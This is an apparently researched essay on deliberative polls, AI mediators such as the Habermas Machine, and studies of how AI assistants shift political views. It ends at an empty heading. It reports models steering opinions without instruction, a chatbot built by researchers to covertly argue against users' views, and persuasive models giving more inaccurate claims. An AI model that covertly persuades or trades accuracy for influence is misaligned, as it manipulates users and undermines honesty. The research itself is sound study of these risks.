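The organisers of the climate poll did not aim to persuade anyone of a particular policy. But participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, and almost all the changes were towards doing more about climate change. Democrats and Republicans generally moved in the same direction. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from about 35% to at least 55%. Democrats became more favourable to a new generation of nuclear power plants. Most Republicans remained wary of a firm 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and natural gas.

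A control group of 661 people answered almost the same questionnaire at the same times without deliberating, and their average views on the most divisive questions hardly moved. On 27 questions, at least 15% of each party had started at opposite extremes of the scale. The deliberators' answers changed significantly compared with the controls' on 22 of these. So the deliberation changed people's minds, mostly in one direction.

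In the terms used earlier for assistants, the poll was neutral in aim and fairly neutral in presentation, but not at all neutral in effect. This could be for a good reason, because accurate information will move people who underestimate the evidence towards the side the evidence supports. The participants initially most opposed to climate policies changed their factual beliefs about climate change the most. People who became more convinced or more worried about climate change also tended to change their policy views more, especially if they had deliberated.

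This is consistent with participants learning something and changing their views as a result, but it doesn't prove it. Someone who comes to support a policy for another reason, such as wanting to agree with a friendly group, may then adjust their beliefs to match. Using net zero as the reference point could also have changed people's views. Because the controls received no briefing, comparing the two groups can't separate the effects of the briefing, the discussion and the experts.

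Some effects were still visible a year later, around the 2022 midterm elections. Among people who called climate the most important issue for their vote, deliberators were 10% more likely than controls to want a Democratic Congress. Among those who gave climate no importance, deliberators were 23% less likely than controls to want one. The researchers conclude that deliberating had tied people's votes more closely to their views on the climate. However, they measured the importance of climate after the deliberation, which may have changed who fell into each category. These comparisons are therefore less reliable than those between all deliberators and all controls.

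The climate poll supports Stray's objection to making zero effect an assistant's goal. A developer that promised zero effect would have to rule out something like that poll, which most people would consider a good way to learn about a subject.

### A moderator who takes a side

Spada and Vreeland tested what happens when moderators don't stay neutral. They studied 107 students in a Yale politics course who were deciding the course's requirements by majority vote. The students didn't know they were in an experiment, and the result of the vote was binding.

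The students met in 24 groups of four to six. In the first discussion, which lasted 15 minutes, they chose between writing three short papers and writing one short and one long paper. Graduate students moderated the groups, each following a randomly assigned script. Neutral moderators only introduced the options and closed the discussion. The others gave a reason for one option at the beginning, in the middle and at the end, and nodded or shook their heads while students spoke. For example, moderators who favoured the long paper said that coming up with ideas is the hardest part of writing, and that three papers need three ideas.

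In groups with a neutral moderator, 17% of students voted for the long paper. A moderator who favoured it raised that share by about 20 percentage points. A moderator who favoured three short papers raised support for those by about 14 points, from 83%, but this result is weak and disappears after controlling for students' earlier preferences. In a second discussion, about exams, moderators who argued for the unpopular option, a single cumulative exam, reduced support for the popular one by almost 20 points.

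These are large effects for three short remarks, especially since the moderators complained that the scripts left them feeling paralysed. But the study is small, and the true uncertainty is probably greater than published, because Spada and Vreeland's calculations treat the students as independent even though everyone in a group heard the same moderator and discussion. It's also unclear whether the moderators' support or their arguments persuaded people, because the scripts contained both. If it was the arguments, an assistant could have the same effect by giving three good reasons for one side without stating a view.

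Other studies that Spada and Vreeland discuss suggest that a moderator's views matter more than their style. In a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in groups' conclusions, and groups moved towards their moderator's preferences. In another experiment, moderators who kept their views to themselves had no robust effect on participants' policy opinions, whether they were active or passive.

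Spada and Vreeland recommend warning participants that a moderator may influence them, finding out moderators' preferences beforehand, and assigning moderators to groups at random or in pairs with opposing views. An AI developer can follow the first two recommendations by finding out the model's leanings and telling users about them. Random assignment does nothing if the same model moderates every conversation, but a user could get some of the benefit by asking models from two companies, if the models don't share the same leanings.

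### Objections to the polls

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that discussion makes like-minded people more extreme. Deliberative polls reduce this risk by assigning people to groups at random, so most groups contain a mix of views. Discussion can also make like-minded groups less extreme, as it did in *Deliberation and Polarization*, an experiment in which 216 people divided real money between themselves and a refugee organisation. Spada and Vreeland suspected that deliberative polls might avoid polarising people because they use professional moderators, who are often trained in resolving conflict. The climate poll counts against this, because it brought the two parties closer together without human moderators.

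A related worry is that people merely drift towards the average of their group. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, examined this in two large online polls that Stanford held with Meta. They checked, for every pair of participants, whether the one who supported a proposal more before the poll still did afterwards. If everyone only moved part of the way to the average, every pair would keep its order.

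Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped. In the 2022 poll, which had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, the median τ was 0.248 for people who deliberated and 0.296 for controls. About 62% of pairs therefore kept their order after deliberation, compared with 65% among people who only answered the survey twice. The difference is small but almost certainly real, since it appeared on 69 of 71 questions. Most of the reordering would have happened anyway, because people rarely give exactly the same answers twice.

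Goyal and colleagues also used a language model to rate 6,232 statements from 116 groups in a third poll, held with American colleges. When a group's discussion was more favourable to a proposal, its members moved further in favour, even those who had said nothing about it. The link was stronger when speakers justified their points, which seems to support the view that good reasons change minds in these polls. But the model rated justification by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes", so a moving story about a cousin who lost a job would score well. The result may therefore partly show that vivid examples persuade people.

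Critics also worry that confident and educated participants dominate. The speaking queue and the 45-second limit partly address this, though they can't make a hesitant speaker as persuasive as a fluent one. In a separate field experiment, several hundred constituents of two US senators considered immigration reform, either in an online discussion or alone. Discussion benefited participants more than thinking alone did, and the researchers found little evidence that differences in education, race or gender made it less valuable. The comparison is relevant to AI assistants because most people who use one to think through a question are alone.

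The philosopher Cristina Lafont has asked why people who took no part in a deliberative poll should accept its results, when many of them will disagree with the participants' conclusions. Defenders of the polls answer that the results show what the whole public would think under good conditions. They also hope that automated moderation will be cheap enough to let far more people deliberate. Neither reply gives non-participants a reason to change their minds, but both are good reasons to publish the arguments that participants found convincing along with the poll's percentages.

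The hardest objection to answer is that the organisers may expect participants to reach a particular view. Before their Finnish experiment, Lindell and colleagues, who include Fishkin, hypothesised that participants' opinions would on average become more progressive. Predicting a shift is different from intending one, and stating the prediction in advance is good scientific practice. The prediction may also be right for a good reason. But a Finnish conservative who read it would have grounds to ask who wrote the briefings and chose the experts, and whether anyone who expected the opposite had checked their work.

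### Polls as a standard for AI

If deliberative polls change minds legitimately, researchers can compare an AI assistant's influence with that of the polls. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) makes this comparison using results from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, including the climate poll. The polls covered 65 proposals, several of them about contested futures. These included ending emissions from coal by 2035, encouraging new nuclear plants, and paying every adult $1,000 a month.

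The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and asked each for their views on one of 12 topics. About three-quarters of them then discussed the topic with one of six models from 2025: GPT-5 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic), Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google), Grok 4 (xAI), Llama 4 Scout (Meta) or V3.1 (DeepSeek). The models' only standing instruction was not to reveal their name or maker. The rest, a control group, talked to a model about travel. Everyone then gave their views again. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, far less than a deliberative poll.

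About 44% of the people who discussed policy said that the conversation had changed their views. On the 0–10 scale, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points for questions about US policy and 1.30 points for questions about chatbots. Part of that movement occurred because people answer inconsistently when asked the same question twice, but views still shifted significantly more than they did after conversations about travel. The shifts were modest compared with those in experiments where researchers tell a model to persuade.

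Hewitt and colleagues then compared each proposal's average shift in the original poll with its average shift after participants talked to a model. Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more after the conversations. The control group showed no such correlation for either set of questions. The six models did not differ significantly in their influence, even though participants found some much more compelling than others.

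A correlation compares patterns and ignores size. Suppose three proposals shifted by +1.0, +0.2 and −0.6 in a poll, and by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2 after conversations with a model. The correlation is 0.99, although the model's effects are only about a third as large. It would still be 0.99 if the model also made people half a point more favourable to every proposal, even though the third would then shift by +0.3 instead of falling as it did in the poll.

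The AI conversations differed from the polls in how they affected disagreement.

| Change on the 0–10 scale | Original polls | AI conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of views (standard deviation), US policy | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Gap between the average Democrat and Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The row on the spread of views is weaker evidence than it looks, because the increase after AI conversations was not significantly different from the change in the control group. Goyal and colleagues also found that views usually converge when people answer a survey twice, even without deliberating. In their 2022 poll, the spread shrank slightly more in the control group than among the deliberators, and it grew on 28 of the 71 questions that people deliberated about. So deliberation does not reliably narrow the spread of views, and repeated surveys may explain some of the narrowing in the original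 polls.

The result on the partisan gap is more convincing, since the gap narrowed in the climate poll compared with its control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than a stranger from the other party to tell users what they want to hear, but their experiment didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that users never met anyone from the other party. A poll participant may have to answer a coal miner who opposes the 2035 date, not just read a model's description of the miner's reasons.

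A narrower gap isn't necessarily better, either. In the climate poll, it narrowed mostly because Republicans moved towards Democrats. Someone who thinks the Republicans were right to begin with would see little improvement in that.

### Why the benchmark should not become a training target

A developer could train a model to reproduce the opinion shifts of past polls, but the researchers who built the benchmark advise against it, partly because a model can move people in the same direction as a poll by worse means. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt give the examples of faulty arguments and telling only one side of the story. All 12 climate and energy proposals in the benchmark call for cutting emissions or expanding alternatives to fossil fuels, so a model that simply campaigned for clean energy would match the climate poll well and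 be rewarded in training.

A shared political slant might explain part of the correlation that Hewitt and colleagues found. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the correlation also appeared among supporters of each party separately and on questions about chatbots, where the parties are less divided.

Another reason is that a model might influence people better than a poll did. If it gives a user an important fact that the briefing left out, and the user then moves in the opposite direction from the poll's participants, the model shouldn't be penalized. Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because too much had changed since the last poll on it, and they expect the same problem with AI. A 2023 poll on how fast to develop AI would be a poor guide to what informed people would think in December 2026.

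Dale and colleagues therefore want developers to use the benchmark to spot possible problems. A near-zero or negative correlation would be a reason to read the conversations and find out what happened. They would use the benchmark alongside tests of whether users come away with accurate beliefs and whether models represent different views fairly. They also plan to try simulated users, so developers could check every new model cheaply and experiment with real people only when the simulation gives an unusual result.

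### Are the shifts in a poll good ones?

The benchmark depends on Dale and colleagues' stated assumption that opinions in deliberative polls change mainly because of good influences, such as new information, reflection and discussion. The climate poll gives this some support, since deliberators learned more about the subject and the number of accurate beliefs they held about the climate grew.

The Bulgarian poll is harder to interpret. After deliberating, far fewer participants wanted the Roma to live in separate neighbourhoods, but more of them believed that Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease. Anyone who treats every shift in a poll as an improvement has to welcome both. Participants may have learned about the effects of poverty and bad housing, which could make both changes reasonable, or the discussions may have spread a prejudice. The percentages alone don't show which happened,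 and the same doubt would remain if an AI model produced these shifts.

The questions about chatbots, which make up more than half of the benchmark's 65 proposals, come from a 2023 poll that Stanford held with Meta. One is whether chatbots should use people's past conversations to offer a better experience, even without informing them. Meta has an interest in the answer, and its Llama model was one of the six in the experiment. Hewitt and colleagues rightly say that developers should worry most when a model departs from a poll in a way that benefits its maker. But if the maker helped to organise the poll, agreement with it could also benefit the maker. There is no sign that Meta slanted this poll, but one organised without a chatbot company would be a better standard for chatbots.

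Dale and colleagues must also assume that another random sample would have moved in much the same way. Organisers could check this by holding the same poll twice. Spada and Vreeland recommend their method for studying information packages as well as moderators, and organisers could adapt it to test the influence of the briefing. In a future climate poll, half the groups could receive a book that takes net zero as its reference point, and the other half a book with the same facts and arguments that starts from today's mix of fuels. If both halves reached similar conclusions, attributing their shifts to good information would be much more reasonable. If they didn't, the difference would show how much of the movement came from the choice of reference point.

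## Can an AI mediator find common ground without taking a side?

An AI mediator reads the opinions of a group's members and drafts statements they could jointly endorse. This gives it many more chances to favour somebody than the climate poll's software had, since that software did not engage with the subject itself. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. Its designers named it after Jürgen Habermas because, as they read him, he argued that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

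### From private opinions to a group statement

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) modelled their AI mediator on human mediators who meet each party in a separate room. Each group usually has five people, who never talk to one another. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
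2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second, smaller model, called a reward model, predicts how each member would rank the candidates, judging from that member's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The members rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
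6. Each member privately criticises the favourite, and the machine uses the criticisms to draft and select revised statements.
7. The members rank the revised statements, then choose between the best of them and the earlier favourite.

The members' own votes decide the outcome, but only among statements that have already won a simulated election.

The reward model learned from rankings by earlier participants. It scores each statement for each person, and the probability that the person prefers a statement scored r₁ to one scored r₂ is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%.

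### One round with three people

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Chloe consider whether the government should slow down AI development. Ana wants full speed, Ben wants a set pace and Chloe wants a halt. To keep the sums short, the machine drafts only three statements:

- A: "Companies should set their own pace and pay for any harm they cause."
- B: "Independent experts should test every powerful model and publish the results."
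- C: "Companies should have to wait 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one."

The reward model predicts these scores:

| Member | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 2.0 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Ben | −0.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Chloe | −1.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Ana's score for A is 0.8 higher than her score for B, so the model predicts a 69% chance that she prefers A. The voting rule uses only the order of each person's scores, not the size of the gaps, so nobody gains influence by feeling more strongly than others.

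Each statement is one person's favourite, so counting first choices would give a three-way tie. The machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. B beats A two to one, because Ben and Chloe prefer it. B also beats C two to one, because Ana and Ben prefer it, so B wins. Sometimes no statement beats all the others, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With three statements, the method then in effect ignores the narrowest win. It also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model writes all 16.

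Chloe now objects that no existing test is good enough, and Ana that testing must not turn into a licence. A revised statement might read: "We agree that independent experts should test every powerful model and publish the results. We disagree about what companies should do while the tests improve. One of us would let them carry on, one would make them wait between models, and one would have them stop." All three could sign this without changing their minds, but they would be agreeing about testing, and the question was about speed.

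The method doesn't guarantee a compromise either. If three members of a group of five put C first, C wins no matter how much the other two dislike it. A rule that maximised the lowest score might choose differently, so whoever picks the voting rule also decides how much weight dissenters get.

### How the machine did against human mediators

The experiments took place in the United Kingdom in 2023, covered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and involved 5,734 people. Only 200 of them were a representative sample, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes the whole group as one. Most of the others joined through an online research platform.

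In 75 groups of about six, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator. These mediators weren't professionals, but they received training and could earn a generous bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. The machine took seconds to write a statement, while the humans took several minutes. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

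A separate panel of 155 judges thought the machine's statements were clearer and more informative than the amateurs'. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Those two qualities matter more than clarity to anyone who wants a neutral mediator.

The criticisms improved the statements. In three batches of groups, 349 in total, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. To test whether people simply liked whatever came last, the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms and then rank statements from two versions of the machine. People ranked the statements higher when the machine had received their criticisms.

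Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the share of members on one side of an issue minus the share on the other, so a group split 80–20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average across the three batches. In the first batch, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change among another 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions.

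A joint statement therefore seems to bring people together in a way that reading several separate opinions does not. The statement need not come from an AI, since groups converged about as much when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

### Which way the groups moved

Tessler and colleagues checked whether the machine favoured the majority by having another language model place each text on a line between "I agree" and "I disagree". People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers. That weight rose to 0.36 in the statements revised after criticism. If the majority's opinions stood at +1 and the minority's at −1, this would move the statement from 0.42 to 0.28. The measure is rough, because a person's place on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in how much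 people said they agreed.

Although the machine gave the minority extra space in the statements, opinion moved towards the majority overall. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. The majority may have had better arguments, or the statements may have shown people where most of the group stood.

The 200 representative participants joined a virtual citizens' assembly for three weekly one-hour sessions. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five of the nine.

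| Position | Support before | Support after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two and weaker for the rest. Views on Brexit didn't move at all.

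A slanted mediator could produce shifts like these, so Tessler and colleagues tested whether people moved more towards a position when more of the machine's statements leaned that way. They found no significant link and concluded that bias in the model had not caused the shifts. That conclusion is somewhat too strong. Their estimate was positive but imprecise (0.11, with a standard error of 0.07), so the data fit a modest effect about as well as none. The test also measured only how far a statement leaned towards yes or no, so it could miss bias in a statement that leaned neither way but left out one side's best argument.

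### Facilitators that join the conversation

Newer systems use general-purpose models that take part in a live chat. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had groups of three divide real money, $7,200 in total, among charities. In the larger of their two studies, 675 people held five-minute discussions, some without a facilitator and some with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version of the facilitator summarised the discussion, and the other posted questions when it detected problems such as agreement without reasons.

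Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but the median group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion, which left little room for an increase. The facilitators did change where the money went. The average share for the Global Fund for Women was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summariser and 5.5 points lower with the questioner than in groups with no facilitator. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and one or two of its 18 comparisons (nine charities for each of two facilitators) might differ by chance, but these two differences remain significant after a correction for that.

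Nobody had told the model to disfavour that charity. From reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the model kept restating splits that members had proposed, and that this repetition made an unusual proposal look more official. If they are right, a mediator can take a side just by summarising what members propose.

The participants didn't seem to mind the facilitator's steering. They preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it made sure everyone was heard. But in the transcripts, members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal as before, and each group sent 14 messages per discussion instead of 15. Participants also trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitator shifted the result. A developer who relied on satisfaction surveys would have missed the steering and might even have rewarded it.

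Facilitation has clearer benefits when a question has a right answer and each person knows part of it. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Some information was available to everyone and some to only one member, and each member's share pointed to a different candidate. Without access to the correct answer, OpenAI's GPT-5 summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when a group agreed too quickly.

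Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose correctly. With an AI facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. A group counted as correct only if all three members picked the best candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous, so some of the gain may come from agreeing more often and not from judging better. But when the facilitator wrote to the whole group, members also revealed more facts about the best candidate that only one of them had known (2.3 against 1.7), which should help a group judge better.

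The pace of AI is partly this kind of question, since one member of a group may know about chip supply and another about arms treaties. But there is no right answer to how much risk to accept, so a facilitator that pushes a group towards unanimity on that question can't be leading it to one.

An AI can also help before the group meets and leave the arguing to the participants. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants thought the issue through with an AI before discussing it with other people. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in these groups shrank by 0.56 on the study's scale, compared with 0.37 in the control groups. Over the whole experiment, average opinion moved about as much in the AI groups as in the control groups.

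Some people will avoid any AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if an AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. This is a problem for a discussion about the future of AI, because the sceptics are one of the sides. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people were also less willing to adopt a partner's wording if they thought the partner was an AI, though this reluctance weakened as AI agents made up more of the group.

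### Agreement without argument

The most common criticism of the Habermas Machine is that its users agree without arguing with each other. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation*, points out that participants only write opinions and rate statements privately, and never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), adds that Tessler and colleagues didn't measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another. Without that measurement, Sætra writes, it is hard to tell whether the machine helps democracy or creates an illusion of consensus.

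Tessler and colleagues accept that people lose something by not meeting, but reply that in private a confident speaker can't dominate and nobody has to please the group. In their experiments, people converged after reading a joint statement but not after reading one another's reasons. This supports using a mediator, but a critic could say that the wording moved people more than the reasons did. No group in these experiments could argue back and forth, so the results don't show whether argument would have worked better. Deliberative polls suggest that it can at least bring opposing parties closer.

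Critics also think the machine has the wrong goal. According to Palomo Hernández, Habermas wanted people to enter a discussion open to agreement, but called consensus "unattainable" and thought a discussion could properly end without it. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation*, likewise questions what kind of agreement the machine produces. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the critics' argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason their way to a conclusion together.

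Whether a group can use the machine and still disagree matters more than whether the machine deserves its name. Palomo Hernández says a group can't, because the design treats a round without agreement as a failure. Tessler and colleagues answer that a statement can describe a wide range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". The revised statement that Ana, Ben and Chloe could sign is such a record, so Tessler and colleagues are right about what the machine can write. But the machine selects statements by predicted endorsement, so it will record a disagreement only when it predicts that people will endorse a statement that does so.

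Palomo Hernández also objects to who sets the questions. A language model generated them from examples written by the researchers, who then removed any questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. One of their examples was whether to "further increase" corporation tax, which implies that it has already gone up. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that this is easy to fix, because groups could choose their own questions.

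### Differences that disappear in the draft

A view that appears in none of the 16 drafts cannot win, whatever the voting rule. The drafting model therefore strongly influences which differences survive, and small design choices can affect that influence. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined notes that xAI's Grok wrote to add context to claims about abortion. The notes leaned against abortion, and the researchers traced the lean to one guideline in Grok's instructions. Without that guideline, the lean was no longer statistically significant.

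Members can object when a draft misrepresents them, but they may not bother. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave an AI their opinion as a rating, a few bullet points or a paragraph, and it wrote a paragraph for them. They were asked to edit the paragraph until it reflected their view, but they changed it only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways. Perhaps most paragraphs were accurate, but it is also easy to accept a fluent one that isn't. The Habermas Machine asks for written criticism, which is a better safeguard than the option to edit, but it still depends on people noticing what is missing.

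The machine also doesn't check facts. According to a sample data sheet in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), it is for people who are already informed. If Ana, Ben and Chloe shared a mistaken belief, the machine could write it into their statement and all three might approve. Tessler and colleagues say that the same can happen in other democratic processes, and that a real assembly should combine the machine with expert testimony and a careful choice of participants. The plan is sensible, but their own assembly had no expert phase, so they haven't tested it.

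A statement that everyone accepts may also have little content. The outside judges' ratings suggest that this wasn't a serious problem in groups of five, but it could become one in larger groups, where more people might object. One proposal is to divide a thousand people into a hundred tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then combine the tables' statements in stages. But if a hundred of those people share a dissenting view and are spread evenly, each table has only one of them. Every table could leave that view out of its statement, and it would be lost at the first stage.

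### A statement to sign or a map of the dispute

A joint statement is most useful when several people have to act on the same text. A union and an employer bringing AI into a warehouse need terms both can sign, even if they disagree about how many jobs will be left in ten years. A statement can also reveal that rivals want the same measure for different reasons. Ana might want independent tests to reassure customers, and Chloe because she expects the models to fail.

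Finding common ground is less useful when the options exclude one another. Supporters of full speed, pacing and a halt could all endorse "AI development should be responsible and benefit everyone", but a government could not use that statement to choose among the three.

In such cases, a mediator can describe the disagreement instead. Pol.is, an online platform that predates the Habermas Machine, has people vote on short statements and groups those who vote alike. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts this with distilling a single consensus statement. The Habermas Machine could do something similar, since, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes, its designers could prompt it to highlight areas of disagreement. For the invented group, the result might look like this:

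| Question | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How long will it take to make very powerful AI safe? | A few years | A few years, with more testing | Decades |
| Would China keep to a treaty? | No | No | Yes, with inspections |
| What risk of catastrophe is worth taking for earlier cures? | Up to 1% | Almost none | Almost none |

The table, unlike the signed statement about testing, shows that Ben and Chloe want the same thing and disagree about two forecasts, so they should look at the evidence on safety research and treaties. It also shows that Ana and Ben agree about China and disagree mainly about how much risk to accept, a disagreement that evidence on treaties won't settle.

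People can also benefit from such a discussion without reaching agreement. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, though neither changed their position on the policy.

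Somebody who asks an assistant about the pace of AI usually has nobody to reach an agreement with. A consensus statement would probably be close to pacing, which is itself one camp's position. A map of the disagreement is the better default here. The assistant still has to choose the map's rows, and leaving out the one on China would hide the main reason some people oppose a halt. It can reduce the risk of such omissions by asking what else would change the user's mind, and a developer can show each column to people from that camp and ask what is missing.

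## What happens when an assistant argues for one side?

An assistant can map a dispute and leave the user to choose a side, or it can pick a side and argue for it. Models can also shift people's views without being told to. In *Hidden Persuaders*, an early experiment, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had US registered voters discuss Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. After five exchanges, Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. In later experiments, researchers told models to persuade people and measured how well the models did.

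### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations. British adults rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. In the average condition, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than people who had no such conversation. Participants who talked to GPT-4o still showed 36–42% of the effect a month later.

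Personal information about the user added only 0.43 points of persuasion on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Facts mattered more, as models told to provide information moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion.

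But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average condition produced fewer than six, 16% of them inaccurate. A user of the most persuasive model would therefore see six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

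The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, its accuracy fell but it did not become more persuasive. Inaccurate claims probably appear because a model that has to produce many claims for one side runs out of good ones. If so, an advocate could drop its weakest claims and lose little influence.

Elections are a harder test because many voters have already chosen a candidate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments in which Hause Lin and colleagues had people exchange three rounds of messages with a model that supported one candidate. The 2,306 participants in the US experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Polskie Radio reported that the model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, and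 the one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters by 2.3. About a third of the effect remained a month later. On a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits.

Science in Poland reported that in Canada, the effect fell by more than half when the model could not use facts and data. But in the United States, Canada and Poland, models told to stay factual still made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones. An assistant that will argue for any candidate on request may therefore still give one side's supporters worse information.

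### Champions, canvassers and petitions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had good reason to try hard. The elite debaters in the study, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
| --- | --- |
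| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13–14 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |

The AI may have won because it wrote more and replied faster (last row). Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to about 51 words and a similar delay, it did no better than the coached debaters. A developer who wants an assistant to argue without overwhelming people could have it make one short point at a time.

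Changing someone's mind is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the models and methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

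### Persuasion in ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers chose the subject and recruited people to discuss it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested an assistant that people used for their own purposes. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 Americans used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. Other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

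The eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point shift could easily be chance. Basic income seldom came up in the covert group. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the platform, 40% of that group never saw it mentioned.

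This comparison somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately. If that effect faded as fast as those in the 2025 experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, which is still four times the covert effect.

Covert persuasion also led users to rate the chatbot as more biased and made them slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A determined company could do more than Velez and colleagues did, for example by training the model to persuade or giving it slanted sources. But their results suggest that surveys exaggerate what a quiet change to a chatbot's instructions would achieve.

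### Telling people what the assistant is doing

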